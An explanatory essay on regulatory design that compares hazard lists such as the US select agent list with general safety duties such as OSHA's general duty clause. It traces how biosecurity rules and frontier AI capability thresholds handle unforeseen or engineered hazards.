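# Hazard Lists and General Safety Duties in Technology Regulation

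## What separates a list of hazards from a general safety duty?

A safety law for factories or power stations, for example, can list hazards one by one, or it can impose a general duty on whoever runs the activity to find and control its risks, including those the law doesn't name. Many legal systems use both designs, sometimes within a single statute.

The American rules on dangerous microbes and toxins work from a list. A laboratory that plans to work with one checks whether it is a "select agent", and Stanford University offers its researchers a look-up tool for this. In August 2026 the list in *HHS select agents and toxins*, on the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, had 36 entries for threats to human health, including ricin, Ebolavirus and the plague bacterium. If the microbe or toxin is listed, the rest of the regulation applies. Its headings in Counsel Stack's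 *Select Agents and Toxins* include registration, security risk assessments, biosafety and training. A microbe that is not on this list or its agricultural counterparts triggers none of those duties, however dangerous it may be.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep the workplace "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to kill or seriously injure employees, according to the text published by OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. The clause does not list these hazards. The University of Utah's *General Duty Clause* explains that OSHA has used the clause against employers over serious dangers that its detailed standards do not cover.

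The select agent list is a *hazard list*, a closed set of named substances, items, events or capabilities that triggers legal or company controls. The workplace clause is a *general duty*, an obligation to control risk that does not name the hazards it covers. The *duty holder* is the person or company that must comply, which is the laboratory under the select agent list and the employer under the workplace clause.

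The two designs overlap somewhat. The general duty covers only "recognized" hazards, so it may not cover a danger that nobody had yet identified. The United States Code's *Duties of employers and employees* (2021) also pairs the general duty with a specific one, which requires employers to follow every detailed standard that OSHA issues.

### Which hazards, and what to do about them

Safety rules differ in which hazards they cover and in what the duty holder must do about them. The set of hazards can be closed or open. People arguing about regulation often treat these two differences as one when they contrast "prescriptive" rules with "flexible" ones.

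A *prescriptive rule* states the exact measure to take. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018), a chapter from an American study of high-hazard industries, gives as examples installing a particular type of valve and inspecting equipment at a set interval. A *goal-based rule* states the result and lets the duty holder decide how to achieve it. A goal-based building code might require that all occupants can get out within a given time, and let the architect decide the number and width of the staircases.

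Either answer to the question about hazards can be combined with either answer to the question about measures, so there are four possible designs. US federal law has a working example of each.

| | The rule prescribes the measures | The rule sets a goal and leaves the means open |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed set of hazards** | Select agent rules: register, and put staff through security risk assessments, before handling a listed organism or toxin | Process safety management: analyse and control the hazards of processes that use listed chemicals |
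| **Open set of hazards** | Consumer product reporting: notify the regulator of any defect that could create a substantial hazard | General duty clause: keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

The top right cell is the easiest to overlook. OSHA's rule on chemical processes, in the eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, covers a closed set of processes. It applies to those that hold a chemical listed in an appendix at or above a stated quantity, and to those with 10,000 pounds or more of certain flammable gases and liquids. For each covered process, the employer must have a team that includes someone with experience of the process work out what could go wrong, what would happen if the safety controls failed, and how human error might contribute. The employer can choose a checklist, a fault tree (a diagram that traces an accident back to its possible causes),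 one of several other named techniques, or an appropriate equivalent. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* describe their own examples as "not the only means of achieving the performance goals".

Employers can choose how to comply, but that choice does not add to the hazards the standard covers. A plant with an excellent method of analysis may still have no duty under this standard to address a reactive chemical that the appendix omits. Only the general duty clause could then require the plant to address it.

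Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act covers any defect that could create a substantial hazard, without listing particular defects, but it requires a specific response. A maker, importer or seller that learns of such a defect must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission, normally within 24 hours.

The columns of the table differ by degree. The chemical process standard lets the employer choose valves and alarms, but it requires the employer to carry out an analysis and revisit it at least every five years. The Academies' framework describes management rules in general as prescriptive too, because they tell firms how to manage themselves. Its grid also distinguishes means from ends, but its second axis separates narrow rules, aimed at one contributor to a problem, from broad rules, aimed at the problem as a whole. US car safety law has hundreds of narrow standards, for lights,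 brakes and so on. Fuel economy law sets a fleet-wide average and lets the manufacturer decide how to reach it. On this grid, the workplace general duty belongs with the broad rules about ends, and safety management programmes belong with the broad rules about means.

Writers in this field use labels inconsistently. The committee found "performance-based" in use for two different designs, and it grouped "goal-based" rules with management systems, whereas other writers would group them with rules about results. It also noted that "prescriptive" often has a negative connotation. The word is used here only in the narrow sense given above. In practice, regulators combine the designs. The National Academies observed that rules requiring management systems tend to operate together with narrower rules on particular sources of risk.

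### Terms from particular industries

Some further terms come from industries where one of these designs has a long history.

A *safety case* is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The operator of an oil platform might write one to show that the crew could survive a gas fire. The setting matters because the same argument may fail for an identical platform further from rescue.

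British law usually limits its general duties. A duty holder must reduce a risk so far as is *reasonably practicable*, and may stop only when further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. A factory owner would have to fit a £500 guard to a machine that could sever a hand, but would not have to rebuild the factory to prevent an occasional bruise.

In export law, a *catch-all control* extends export restrictions to unlisted items because of their intended use or user. For example, an ordinary pump normally needs no licence, but an exporter who learns that the buyer makes chemical weapons must get one.

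Nuclear engineers work with a list of events. A *design-basis accident* is a postulated accident that a plant must be designed to withstand, such as the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. A *beyond-design-basis event* is more severe than those accidents or different from them, such as a flood that knocks out the mains supply and the backup generators together.

### Five ways a hazard can escape a rule

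When a regime misses something, the reason matters, because different gaps call for different repairs. There are five main routes.

1. The hazard was known but unlisted. Sometimes the cause is delay. The SARS coronavirus caused an international outbreak in 2003 and joined the select agents only in 2012; it appears in *HHS and USDA Select Agents and Toxins* (2012), the official list of that December. The time between evidence of a hazard and the date on which a list covers it is the *revision lag*, here about nine years. In other cases the drafters leave a known hazard out on purpose. The chemical process standard does not apply to oil and gas drilling, or to many flammable liquids in unpressurised tanks.

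2. It is an altered version of a listed hazard. A small change to a molecule or a genome can take it outside the wording of an entry. Drafters can anticipate some of this, and the select agent rules do extend to genetically modified forms of the listed organisms.

3. It arises from a combination. Two chemicals that are tame on their own can react violently together, and a list of single substances will not show it. The chemical process standard requires employers to record what foreseeable accidental mixing would do, but only for processes that already fall under the standard.

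4. It is more severe than the rule assumed. The hazard has its place in the rules, and the estimate of its size is wrong. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had defences against tsunamis, and the wave of March 2011 was far higher than those defences could hold back.

5. It is new in kind, so that the drafters had no category for it. Prions, the agents of mad cow disease, are misfolded proteins without genes of their own. A rule written around bacteria and viruses would have had no place for them.

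Revising a list faster would shorten the delay in covering a hazard that is known but unlisted. It would do little about a new kind of hazard, because nobody would know what entry to propose. A general duty should cover a known hazard at once, at least on paper, but a duty limited to recognised hazards may not cover one that no expert has yet recognised. A real case can also fit more than one category. A virus assembled from parts of two others is a combination, and if one of those two is on the list, the new virus is also an altered version of a listed one.

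### Why the question arises for AI

People who write rules for artificial intelligence now face the same choice, and they often have to describe a danger before any system has displayed it. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. These companies commonly set *capability thresholds*, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must act. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and one of them concerns models that give people with modest resources real help towards a chemical or biological attack. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced the first version of Google's framework in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, which looked ahead to risks that models of the day did not yet pose. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*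 (2026) derives the levels from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. It treats a model that reaches none of its thresholds as an acceptable risk, though Google also undertakes to keep looking for further areas of danger. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds to be a shared feature of twelve developers' policies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the companies' practices into law. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Naming capabilities in advance is one response to that dilemma, but an ability that nobody foresaw could emerge without crossing any threshold.

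### Tests for comparing regimes

Export control and aviation safety have little in common on the surface, but four questions can be put to either.

A review of a safety regime should identify which hazards it missed and how it missed them, since a regime that misses hazards arising from combinations needs a different fix from one that updates too slowly. The historical record will tend to make every design look worse than it was, because accidents leave inquiries and court records, while hazards caught early leave much less.

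For a list, the length of a gap in coverage is the revision lag. A general duty has no list to revise, so the fair equivalent is the time between evidence of the hazard and action on it by a duty holder or an inspector. Both ends of that interval are open to argument, because evidence builds up gradually and experts disagree about when it was sufficient. Frequent revision does not guarantee a short gap. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, counted four editions of Google's framework in 23 months, which is quick by the standards of legislation, but a new edition helps only if it covers the hazard that the last one missed.

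A new entry on the list, a catch-all control, a court ruling, a change in industry practice or a disaster may have closed the gap. A regime deserves more credit if officials found and closed the gap themselves than if they closed it after people had died.

Regimes differ in who has to prove what. Under the select agent rules, the Secretary of Health and Human Services must first determine that an organism has the potential to pose a severe threat. Once the organism is listed, the burden shifts to the laboratory, which must apply in writing with scientific evidence if it wants an exemption for a weakened strain. Under the workplace general duty, OSHA has to prove its case against the employer. Under a safety case regime, the operator has to show that the installation is safe enough. Under Google's own framework, the company assesses its models and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable,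 involving outside experts when it sees a need.

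## When does it pay to specify hazards in advance?

To list a hazard, officials have to study it, agree on a wording and publish the entry. Under a general duty, most of that work comes later, when an employer decides what to do about a danger and an inspector or a court decides whether that response was enough. Lawyers and economists have studied this choice for decades, often with examples from outside safety law, and their arguments suggest how each approach is likely to work for an unforeseen hazard.

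### The cost of writing and the cost of applying

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice between rules and standards as largely a matter of timing. For him, the content of a "rule" is set before people act, while a judge or official decides the content of a "standard" afterwards. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, and an obligation to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. By this definition, a hazard list is a rule about which hazards count, and a general duty is a standard. OSHA calls its detailed regulations "standards", which can be confusing because many of them are rules in Kaplow's sense.

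Rules typically cost more to create than standards, because the lawmaker has to find out in advance what the law should require. Standards tend to cost more to apply, because each person has to work out what the law demands of them, and an adjudicator has to work it out again after the event. The lawmaker bears the cost of creating the law only once, but duty holders and courts bear the cost of applying it every time, so which design is cheaper depends on how often people will use the law.

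The figures in this section's calculations are illustrative. Suppose a list costs 500 to write and 2 to apply in each case, while a general duty costs 50 to write and 8 to apply.

| Number of cases | Total cost of the list | Total cost of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 540 | 210 |
| 75 | 650 | 650 |
| 200 | 900 | 1,650 |

The list costs 450 more to write than the duty and saves 6 per case, so the two break even at 75 cases. If officials have to rewrite the whole list once, at full cost, the break-even point rises to about 158 cases. If instead past rulings make the duty easier to interpret and cut its cost per case from 8 to 5, the break-even point rises to 150 cases.

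The same reasoning applies to single entries. Thousands of workshops have machines with exposed blades, so a specific rule on blade guards is probably worth the effort of writing. A reaction that could occur at only two chemical plants may not justify an entry. Drafters cannot weigh the effort against the benefit for an unforeseen hazard, because they don't know what the entry should contain or how many cases it would settle. A general duty lets them postpone the work until the hazard appears, so on cost alone Kaplow's analysis supports using a duty for hazards that are rare or unknown.

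The choice between a rule and a standard affects how people behave as well as what the law costs. Kaplow argued that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can find out cheaply what it requires. A standard may get its precise content only after they have acted. That delay is tolerable when a hazard injures one worker at a time, because other employers can learn from an early ruling, but much less so when a hazard could destroy a town the first time it occurs.

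The National Academies raised a similar worry about general duties that rely on penalties after an accident. A firm may underestimate its liability because it believes that no accident will happen, or because bankruptcy and insurance limit what it would have to pay. The committee thought that such penalties might be unacceptable as the only form of control where the harm could be catastrophic. Economic models of law usually assume that people respond rationally to legal incentives. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin 2000) relaxed this assumption. The assumption is especially weak for unforeseen hazards, because a firm can hardly weigh the penalty for an accident it has not imagined.

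Kaplow also distinguished when lawmakers decide a law's content from how detailed that content is. A list is a rule whether it has three entries or three thousand. More detail will help if the list misses hazards because its categories are crude, but adding detail about known hazards will not help if it misses others because nobody knew about them when the drafters wrote it.

### Three qualities of a rule

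How precisely to word a rule depends on more than the number of cases. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, the legal scholar Diver proposed three qualities to look for. A rule is *transparent* if its words have a clear meaning that everyone in its audience shares. It is *accessible* if people can apply it to a real situation without much effort. It is *congruent* if it produces the behaviour the policymaker wanted.

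Diver's main example was the retirement of airline pilots. The American rule in force in 1983, when Diver wrote, barred anyone from piloting a commercial flight after their sixtieth birthday. Diver compared it with two alternatives, one barring any pilot who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident" and the other using tables that combined age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements.

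The age limit is very transparent, but it grounds many safe pilots and may leave some dangerous ones flying. The "unreasonable risk" version seems closest to the rule's purpose, yet two examiners could easily disagree about the same pilot. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but they are laborious to use. Adding exceptions to the age limit doesn't solve the problem. An exception for "reasonably healthy" pilots makes the rule vague again, and one for pilots who can run five miles in 40 minutes tests something other than the ability to fly.

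Like the age limit, a hazard list is quick to check but may omit something dangerous. Diver noted that a rulemaker may fail to foresee every circumstance, that amending a rule is costly, and that society bears the harm done during the revision lag. With vague rules, the problem is that people misinterpret them. More transparency may therefore replace "errors of misapplication" with "errors of misspecification", meaning that officials make fewer mistakes in applying the rule but the rule itself is wrong more often.

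On this account, a list will omit unforeseen hazards, while a general duty will cover them on paper but lead to disputes about what it required. Diver expected the better choice to depend on the setting. Agencies with crowded caseloads or scattered inspectors, such as OSHA, have reason to prefer transparent rules. Where misclassification has especially serious consequences, Diver expected rational policymakers to choose flexible or intricate formulas. He also expected large bodies such as legislatures to favour vague wording, because members who disagree about details can still vote for it. A statute may therefore contain a general duty more because legislators compromised than because they planned for unknown hazards.

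### Why broad duties can produce cautious behaviour

Diver's analysis does not settle whether firms and regulators will use the freedom that vague wording gives them. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) examines that question in British finance. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, was shifting its emphasis from detailed rules to broad principles. Black identified seven paradoxes, concerning interpretation, communication, compliance, enforcement, internal management, ethics and trust. In each, principles-based regulation can produce a benefit or its opposite, and sometimes both at once in different parts of the same regime.

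The paradox of enforcement applies most directly to unforeseen hazards. Black wrote that principles can save regulators "from their own lack of foresight" in a way that detailed rules cannot. But regulators may settle into conservative interpretations, particularly when politicians give little support to tough enforcement. They may then wait for a more familiar case instead of acting on a new danger, even when they have the legal power to act.

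Firms may be equally cautious. Principles leave them free to find new ways of complying, but a firm that cannot tell what enforcers will accept may stick to conventional measures. If a new hazard needs an unconventional measure, firms under a general duty could fail to adopt it, even though the duty's wording plainly covers the hazard.

Broad duties also shift work onto a firm's own compliance staff. Black argued that principles can strengthen compliance systems only where they are already strong, and cited research suggesting that these systems were the least developed of financial institutions' internal controls. Principles-based regulation can also build trust between regulator and firm, but it needs a good deal of trust to work at all. This is discouraging for a new industry, where hazards are likely to be least familiar and regulators and firms have had little time to develop a working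 relationship.

Black favoured tiers over detailed rules alone, since many of the paradoxes arise under such rules too. In a tiered system, rules support the principles in some areas, and principles stop firms from exploiting gaps between the rules. The FSA's handbook still ran to several thousand pages after its change of approach. Finance is also an imperfect guide to safety law, because the FSA had extensive enforcement powers of its own and seldom needed the courts. Until shortly before then, many other British regulators, including those for health and safety, had often had to prosecute in magistrates' courts to impose any formal sanction. A regulator that must persuade a court may find it harder to use a broad duty against an unfamiliar hazard.

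The balance between principles and rules can also change as a regulator learns. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulation of frontier AI start with principles and move toward rules.

### Rules about means and rules about ends

The National Academies adapted their grid of regulatory designs from the work of regulation scholar Cary Coglianese. The grid's distinction between means and ends helps predict which unexpected problems a rule can handle.

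The Academies' example is the oily water that offshore platforms discharge. A regulator could require a particular technology for separating oil from water, or it could limit the concentration of oil in the discharge. Suppose operators adopt a new drilling chemical that makes the separator work badly. An operator with the required separator still complies with the first rule while more oil enters the sea. Under the second rule, the operator is in breach and has to find a remedy, even though the regulator never thought of the chemical. Suppose the chemical is also poisonous to fish. Neither rule covers that harm, because both address only oil. A narrow rule about ends covers an unforeseen cause of a harm the regulator had in mind, but not an unforeseen kind of harm.

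A broader rule, such as a duty to avoid harming marine life, would cover the poison as well, but compliance is harder to check before harm occurs. For rare accidents, a good record is weak evidence of safety. A plant with a 1% chance of exploding each year has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without an explosion, and a plant ten times safer has about a 99% chance. If neither exploded in that time, an inspector who looked only at results could not tell which was safer.

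Rules that require a management system avoid some of this difficulty, because the regulator can check before any accident whether the firm has looked for hazards and planned for them. The National Academies noted that sources of risk may be "complex and unknown to the regulator". A firm that knows its own plant has a better chance of finding them, but only if it has the skill and makes a serious effort. Small firms may need to hire or train people to do the analysis, and an agency without expert staff may be unable to tell a thorough analysis from a poor one.

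### How many hazards is a list missing?

Simple arithmetic shows how much the revision lag matters. Suppose that evidence of a new hazard emerges once every two years on average, a rate of 0.5 a year, and that officials take six years to list each one. The average number of known hazards waiting for an entry is the rate multiplied by the lag:

0.5 per year × 6 years = 3 hazards

If new hazards appear four times as often, at 2 a year, and the lag stays at six years, the average rises to 12. Officials would have to cut the lag to 1.5 years to keep the average at 3. A list that has worked tolerably for decades can therefore become inadequate because the technology has begun to change faster, even if the agency that maintains the list has not declined.

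The calculation assumes that hazards appear at a steady rate, that the average lag stays stable, and that every hazard is eventually listed. The stable lag is the most doubtful assumption. An agency with the staff to process one new entry a year could easily keep up with 0.5 new hazards a year, but at 2 a year its backlog would grow by one hazard every year and the lag would lengthen without limit. The calculation also weights every hazard equally, although one lethal omission may matter more than a dozen minor ones. It understates the true gap because it leaves out hazards for which no evidence exists yet.

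### Combining a list with a duty

A list may prevent more harm than a general duty that covers everything, because firms comply with the list more reliably. Suppose a list covers 70% of the harm an industry could cause, and firms comply with it 90% of the time. If compliance prevents the harm completely, the list prevents 63% of the total (0.70 × 0.90). A general duty covers all of the harm, but firms may be unsure what it requires or doubt that anyone will enforce it. If they therefore comply only half the time, the duty prevents 50%.

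A regulator can also keep the list and apply the duty to whatever the list omits. The duty then controls half of the remaining 30% of harm, which adds 15 percentage points and brings the total controlled to 78%.

| Assumptions | List alone | Duty alone | List with duty as backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 63% | 50% | 78% |
| List covers only 50% of harm | 45% | 50% | 70% |
| Firms meet the duty 60% of the time for listed hazards and 27% for unlisted ones | 63% | 50% | 71% |

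The second row could describe a list that has fallen behind its industry. With the other figures unchanged, the duty alone does better than the list alone once listed hazards account for less than about 56% of harm. The third row may be more realistic than the first, because firms probably comply with a general duty most often for familiar dangers, which a list would tend to include. Even if overall compliance is 50%, the rate for unlisted hazards could be much lower, and the backstop would add only 8 points instead of 15.

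All three rows are based on the assumption that adding the duty doesn't change compliance with the list. Compliance might fall if inspectors spend time on difficult general duty cases instead of checking listed hazards. On the starting figures, it would have to fall from 90% to below about 69% before the list and duty together controlled less harm than the list alone.

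## How has the select agent list coped with new and engineered organisms?

Congress built the select agent programme in two stages. In 1995 an Ohio man obtained plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection. The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 then required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list dangerous agents and control their transfer between laboratories, but it did little to regulate laboratories that simply kept the listed agents they already had. After anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 extended the controls to possession and use. It also required the Department of Agriculture (USDA) to keep a parallel list for threats to animals and plants.

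Before listing an organism or toxin, the Secretary of HHS must consider how it affects human health, how contagious it is and how it spreads, whether effective treatments and vaccines exist, and anything else the Secretary considers appropriate. The Secretary must also review the list at least every two years. To change it, officials normally publish a proposed rule, collect comments and then issue a final rule.

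A laboratory with a listed agent must control who enters and keep an inventory. Everyone with access needs an FBI background check, and violations can bring fines and up to ten years in prison, according to the National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010). The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) reports that, outside the select agent programme, no overarching federal biosafety law has enforceable penalties. Research on an unlisted organism therefore falls mostly under guidelines and the conditions of government grants, and a privately funded laboratory may be free to ignore both.

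### How long the list takes to change

HHS did not publish the rule adding the SARS coronavirus to the select agent list until October 2012, more than nine years after the 2003 outbreak, which killed nearly 800 people. In the year after the outbreak, researchers caught the virus in laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing, so officials had early warning that stored samples were dangerous too. Laboratories had biosafety guidelines for the virus before the listing, but nobody needed to register or pass an FBI check to keep it.

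HHS moved faster after COVID-19. In November 2021 it listed certain laboratory-made hybrids, or chimeras, of the SARS virus and SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Scientists had published the SARS-CoV-2 genome about 22 months earlier. HHS used an interim final rule, which took effect immediately, with public comment afterwards. Officials can evidently act within two years when they think a danger is pressing. The entry covers only this pairing of viruses and does not settle how the rules should treat hybrids in general.

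SARS-CoV-2 itself stayed off the list. By 2021 it was infecting people in almost every country, so restricting laboratory stocks would have done little to limit access to it and would probably have hampered work on tests and vaccines. The National Research Council had already noted that listing depends partly on how common an agent is in nature and whether countermeasures exist. Omissions like this reflect a judgement about whether listing would be useful, so revising the list faster would not change them.

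Removing an agent is also slow. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* describes rules of December 2024 that dropped five agents: African horse sickness virus, a maize pathogen, and three species of *Brucella*, which infect livestock and sometimes people. Officials had published proposals in 2020 and again in 2024. Laboratories had to keep meeting security requirements for all five until the change took effect in January 2025.

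| Case | Starting point | Change to the list | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS coronavirus | Outbreak, 2003 | Listed, late 2012 | More than 9 years |
| Chimeras of SARS and SARS-CoV-2 | SARS-CoV-2 genome published, January 2020 | Listed, November 2021 | About 22 months |
| Five agents thought not to need listing | First proposal, 2020 | Removed, January 2025 | More than 4 years |

Officials must review the list every two years, but they have no deadline for finishing revisions. Some of the delay comes from consultation, which can improve the result. After receiving comments on the 2024 proposal, HHS dropped a plan to remove botulinum-producing bacteria from Tier 1, the group with the strictest security.

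### Why the list looks backwards

The government asked the National Research Council, which advised it on science, whether officials could predict from an organism's genome sequence that it belonged on the select agent list. Such predictions might allow the list to cover microbes that nobody had seen before. In 2010 the Council's committee answered that making these predictions was not feasible.

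One obstacle was that select agent status is only partly biological. Officials also consider public perception, economic impact and intelligence reports, none of which can be read from a genome. The other obstacle was that nobody could tell from a genome how dangerous an organism would be. The committee judged that it is easiest to predict what a single protein does, harder to predict how a group of proteins acts together, and harder still to predict how a whole organism behaves in a controlled environment. Infectious disease is the hardest to predict because it depends on how organisms interact in their natural surroundings. The committee concluded that, for the foreseeable future, actual experience with an agent would be the only reliable guide to its danger.

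The committee accepted that the regulations do not cover novel agents, whether natural or synthetic. Officials consider listing a new agent only after scientists have named it and studied how it causes disease, how great a threat it poses and which countermeasures work. The committee called the regulations "appropriately backwards-looking". It thought they should make the most dangerous known agents harder to obtain, mainly by tracking each stock as it passes between registered holders. It expected better biosafety in laboratories and clinics to offer more protection against unknown pathogens.

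That position is reasonable for a programme that tracks physical samples, since nobody can inventory an organism that does not exist yet. It is less reassuring for the system as a whole, because the other safeguards have much weaker legal force.

The committee did suggest a way to handle altered versions of listed agents. Strains of a single species vary, both naturally and through genetic engineering, so each name on the list corresponds to what the National Research Council called a "cloud" of related sequences. Some close relatives, such as vaccine strains, should stay unregulated. A company that makes DNA to order has to decide from the sequence alone whether a customer has requested the genome of a listed agent, and a name gives it little help with borderline sequences.

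The committee proposed using software to compare a sequence with those of the listed agents and determine whether it was close enough to count as one of them. It called this classification, as distinct from prediction, which would involve identifying danger in a sequence unlike anything known. The committee offered classification for consideration but did not recommend it. It also described a "yellow flag" system, outside the regulations, that would draw attention to individual sequences of concern and that officials could update more quickly.

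Whether classification would be enough depended on which threats were realistic. The committee thought it was feasible to modify a listed agent, and classification could handle the result. It thought that combining parts of known organisms into a new pathogen was possible but unlikely to work without a large research effort. Classification could handle these combinations with more development. It could not handle a pathogen designed from scratch, but the committee thought designing one was beyond the science of the day.

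### Which of the committee's assumptions have weakened

The committee expected synthetic pathogens to consist largely or entirely of genes from existing ones. It described the design of whole genomes as science fiction and could point to only a few proteins that scientists had designed to fold in a new way. Protein design has since become an established field, and its pioneer David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that an AI model had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the viruses worked. The viruses were small, harmless to people and modelled on a known virus, so they are a long way from a designed human pathogen. The Congressional Research Service cautions that researchers must make and test an AI-generated design to find out whether it does anything.

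Classification also assumes that a dangerous sequence will resemble a known one. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past the software that screens DNA orders, and that updated software then caught most of them. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four updated tools and found that two reliably detected even short sequences and that further upgrades improved the others, but still called for new approaches to screening. The updates closed a gap before any known attack had exploited it, which is a better record than that of most revisions to the list. However, they addressed only a type of change that researchers had thought to test.

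Other parts of the 2010 analysis have held up better. Economic impact and the availability of vaccines still cannot be determined from a genome, and success with single proteins does not amount to predicting disease in a population. The committee also said that anyone who can predict danger from a sequence can design a dangerous sequence. If that is right, progress in biological design should eventually give regulators better predictions, though they may never be certain enough for a criminal statute.

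### From named organisms to outcomes

The government also oversees risky experiments through conditions on research funding, which have come to rely less on lists of named agents. Its 2012 policy dealt with dual-use research, meaning legitimate work whose results someone could misuse. The policy covered a project only if it involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins and could produce one of seven kinds of result, such as making the agent spread more easily. It did not cover a project that made an unlisted virus more transmissible. Guidance issued in 2017 filled part of this gap by covering any pathogen, whatever its species, that was likely to spread widely and cause severe disease in people.

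A policy of May 2024 combined these controls and, according to The Dispatch, expanded both the list of agents and the types of experiment that needed oversight. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the change to the COVID-19 pandemic and to concern about American-funded work in Wuhan on bat viruses distantly related to SARS-CoV-2. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing officials to revise or replace the policy.

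The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It describes itself as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It applies to work with any biological agent, a term that includes bacteria, viruses, fungi, prions and their synthetic components, if the work could lead to one of seven outcomes:

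1. making the agent more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity to it or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
3. making it resist treatment or evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. generating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

These outcomes closely follow the seven in the 2012 policy, but a second test has replaced the list of 15 agents. The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a serious loss of agricultural trade. Without that test, the seven outcomes would cover a great deal of routine microbiology.

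| Policy | Organisms covered | What brings a project under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 listed agents and toxins | One of seven experimental results |
| 2024 | A longer list, plus potential pandemic pathogens | A wider range of experimental results |
| 2026 | Any biological agent | One of seven outcomes, with possible significant harm to society |

The 2026 policy still contains a closed list, but it lists outcomes rather than organisms, so a previously unknown virus can fall within it the day it is discovered. The policy also covers the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells. The drafters treated them as an example of the first outcome.

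The government will not fund research that seeks or achieves one of these outcomes and could cause significant harm to society, or that has a substantial risk of doing so. It calls such research "dangerous gain-of-function research". If the outcome is only possible, the researcher and an institutional committee must assess the risks and benefits and plan how to avoid it. An independent federal panel then reviews the project and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.

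Experiments sometimes produce unexpected results. If at any point a funded project may meet the definition of dangerous research, the lead researcher must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that fails to recognise and report such research can lose current funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. This rule is stricter in one respect than the workplace general duty, which covers only recognised hazards, because a scientist who fails to notice the danger may still be penalised.

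The 2026 policy also shifts the burden of proof to researchers. HHS has to justify adding an organism to the select agent list, but under the policy researchers must declare in writing whether their own projects meet the definition. Institutions certify the applications, and the federal panel may audit up to 25% of the negative declarations each year. These checks matter because researchers who want grants have an obvious incentive to declare that their projects don't meet the definition.

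The policy binds institutions that take federal money for life sciences research and only encourages others to follow it. It prohibits purely computational work, such as designing an organism on a computer, only if a country or organisation of concern is involved. It also leaves the select agent rules in force, so the United States now has both a statutory list of organisms and a broader duty attached to funding. The NIH (2026), the main federal funder of medical research, proposed a similar widening in August. Its draft biosafety policy would extend rules written for genetically engineered material to all biohazards.

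### The dispute over vague wording

Researchers objected to the breadth of the new definition. Experts had already called the executive order vague in May 2025, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported. Even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long advocated stricter controls, criticized the policy that followed. He said its implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to a news report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research.

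Both had viewed the 2024 policy more favorably. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that Lipsitch gave it an A minus and found it "a lot clearer and more specific" than earlier guidance. Gronvall also welcomed it but warned that its success would depend on how officials interpreted it. The comparison suggests that dropping the list of agents made the 2026 policy somewhat less clear, but critics may also be reacting to its ban on work that the 2024 policy would have put through review.

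The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) argued that stopping such broadly defined categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). An expert quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill. Unlisted organisms are part of that gap, but the policies of 2017 and 2024 had already covered the ones most likely to cause a pandemic.

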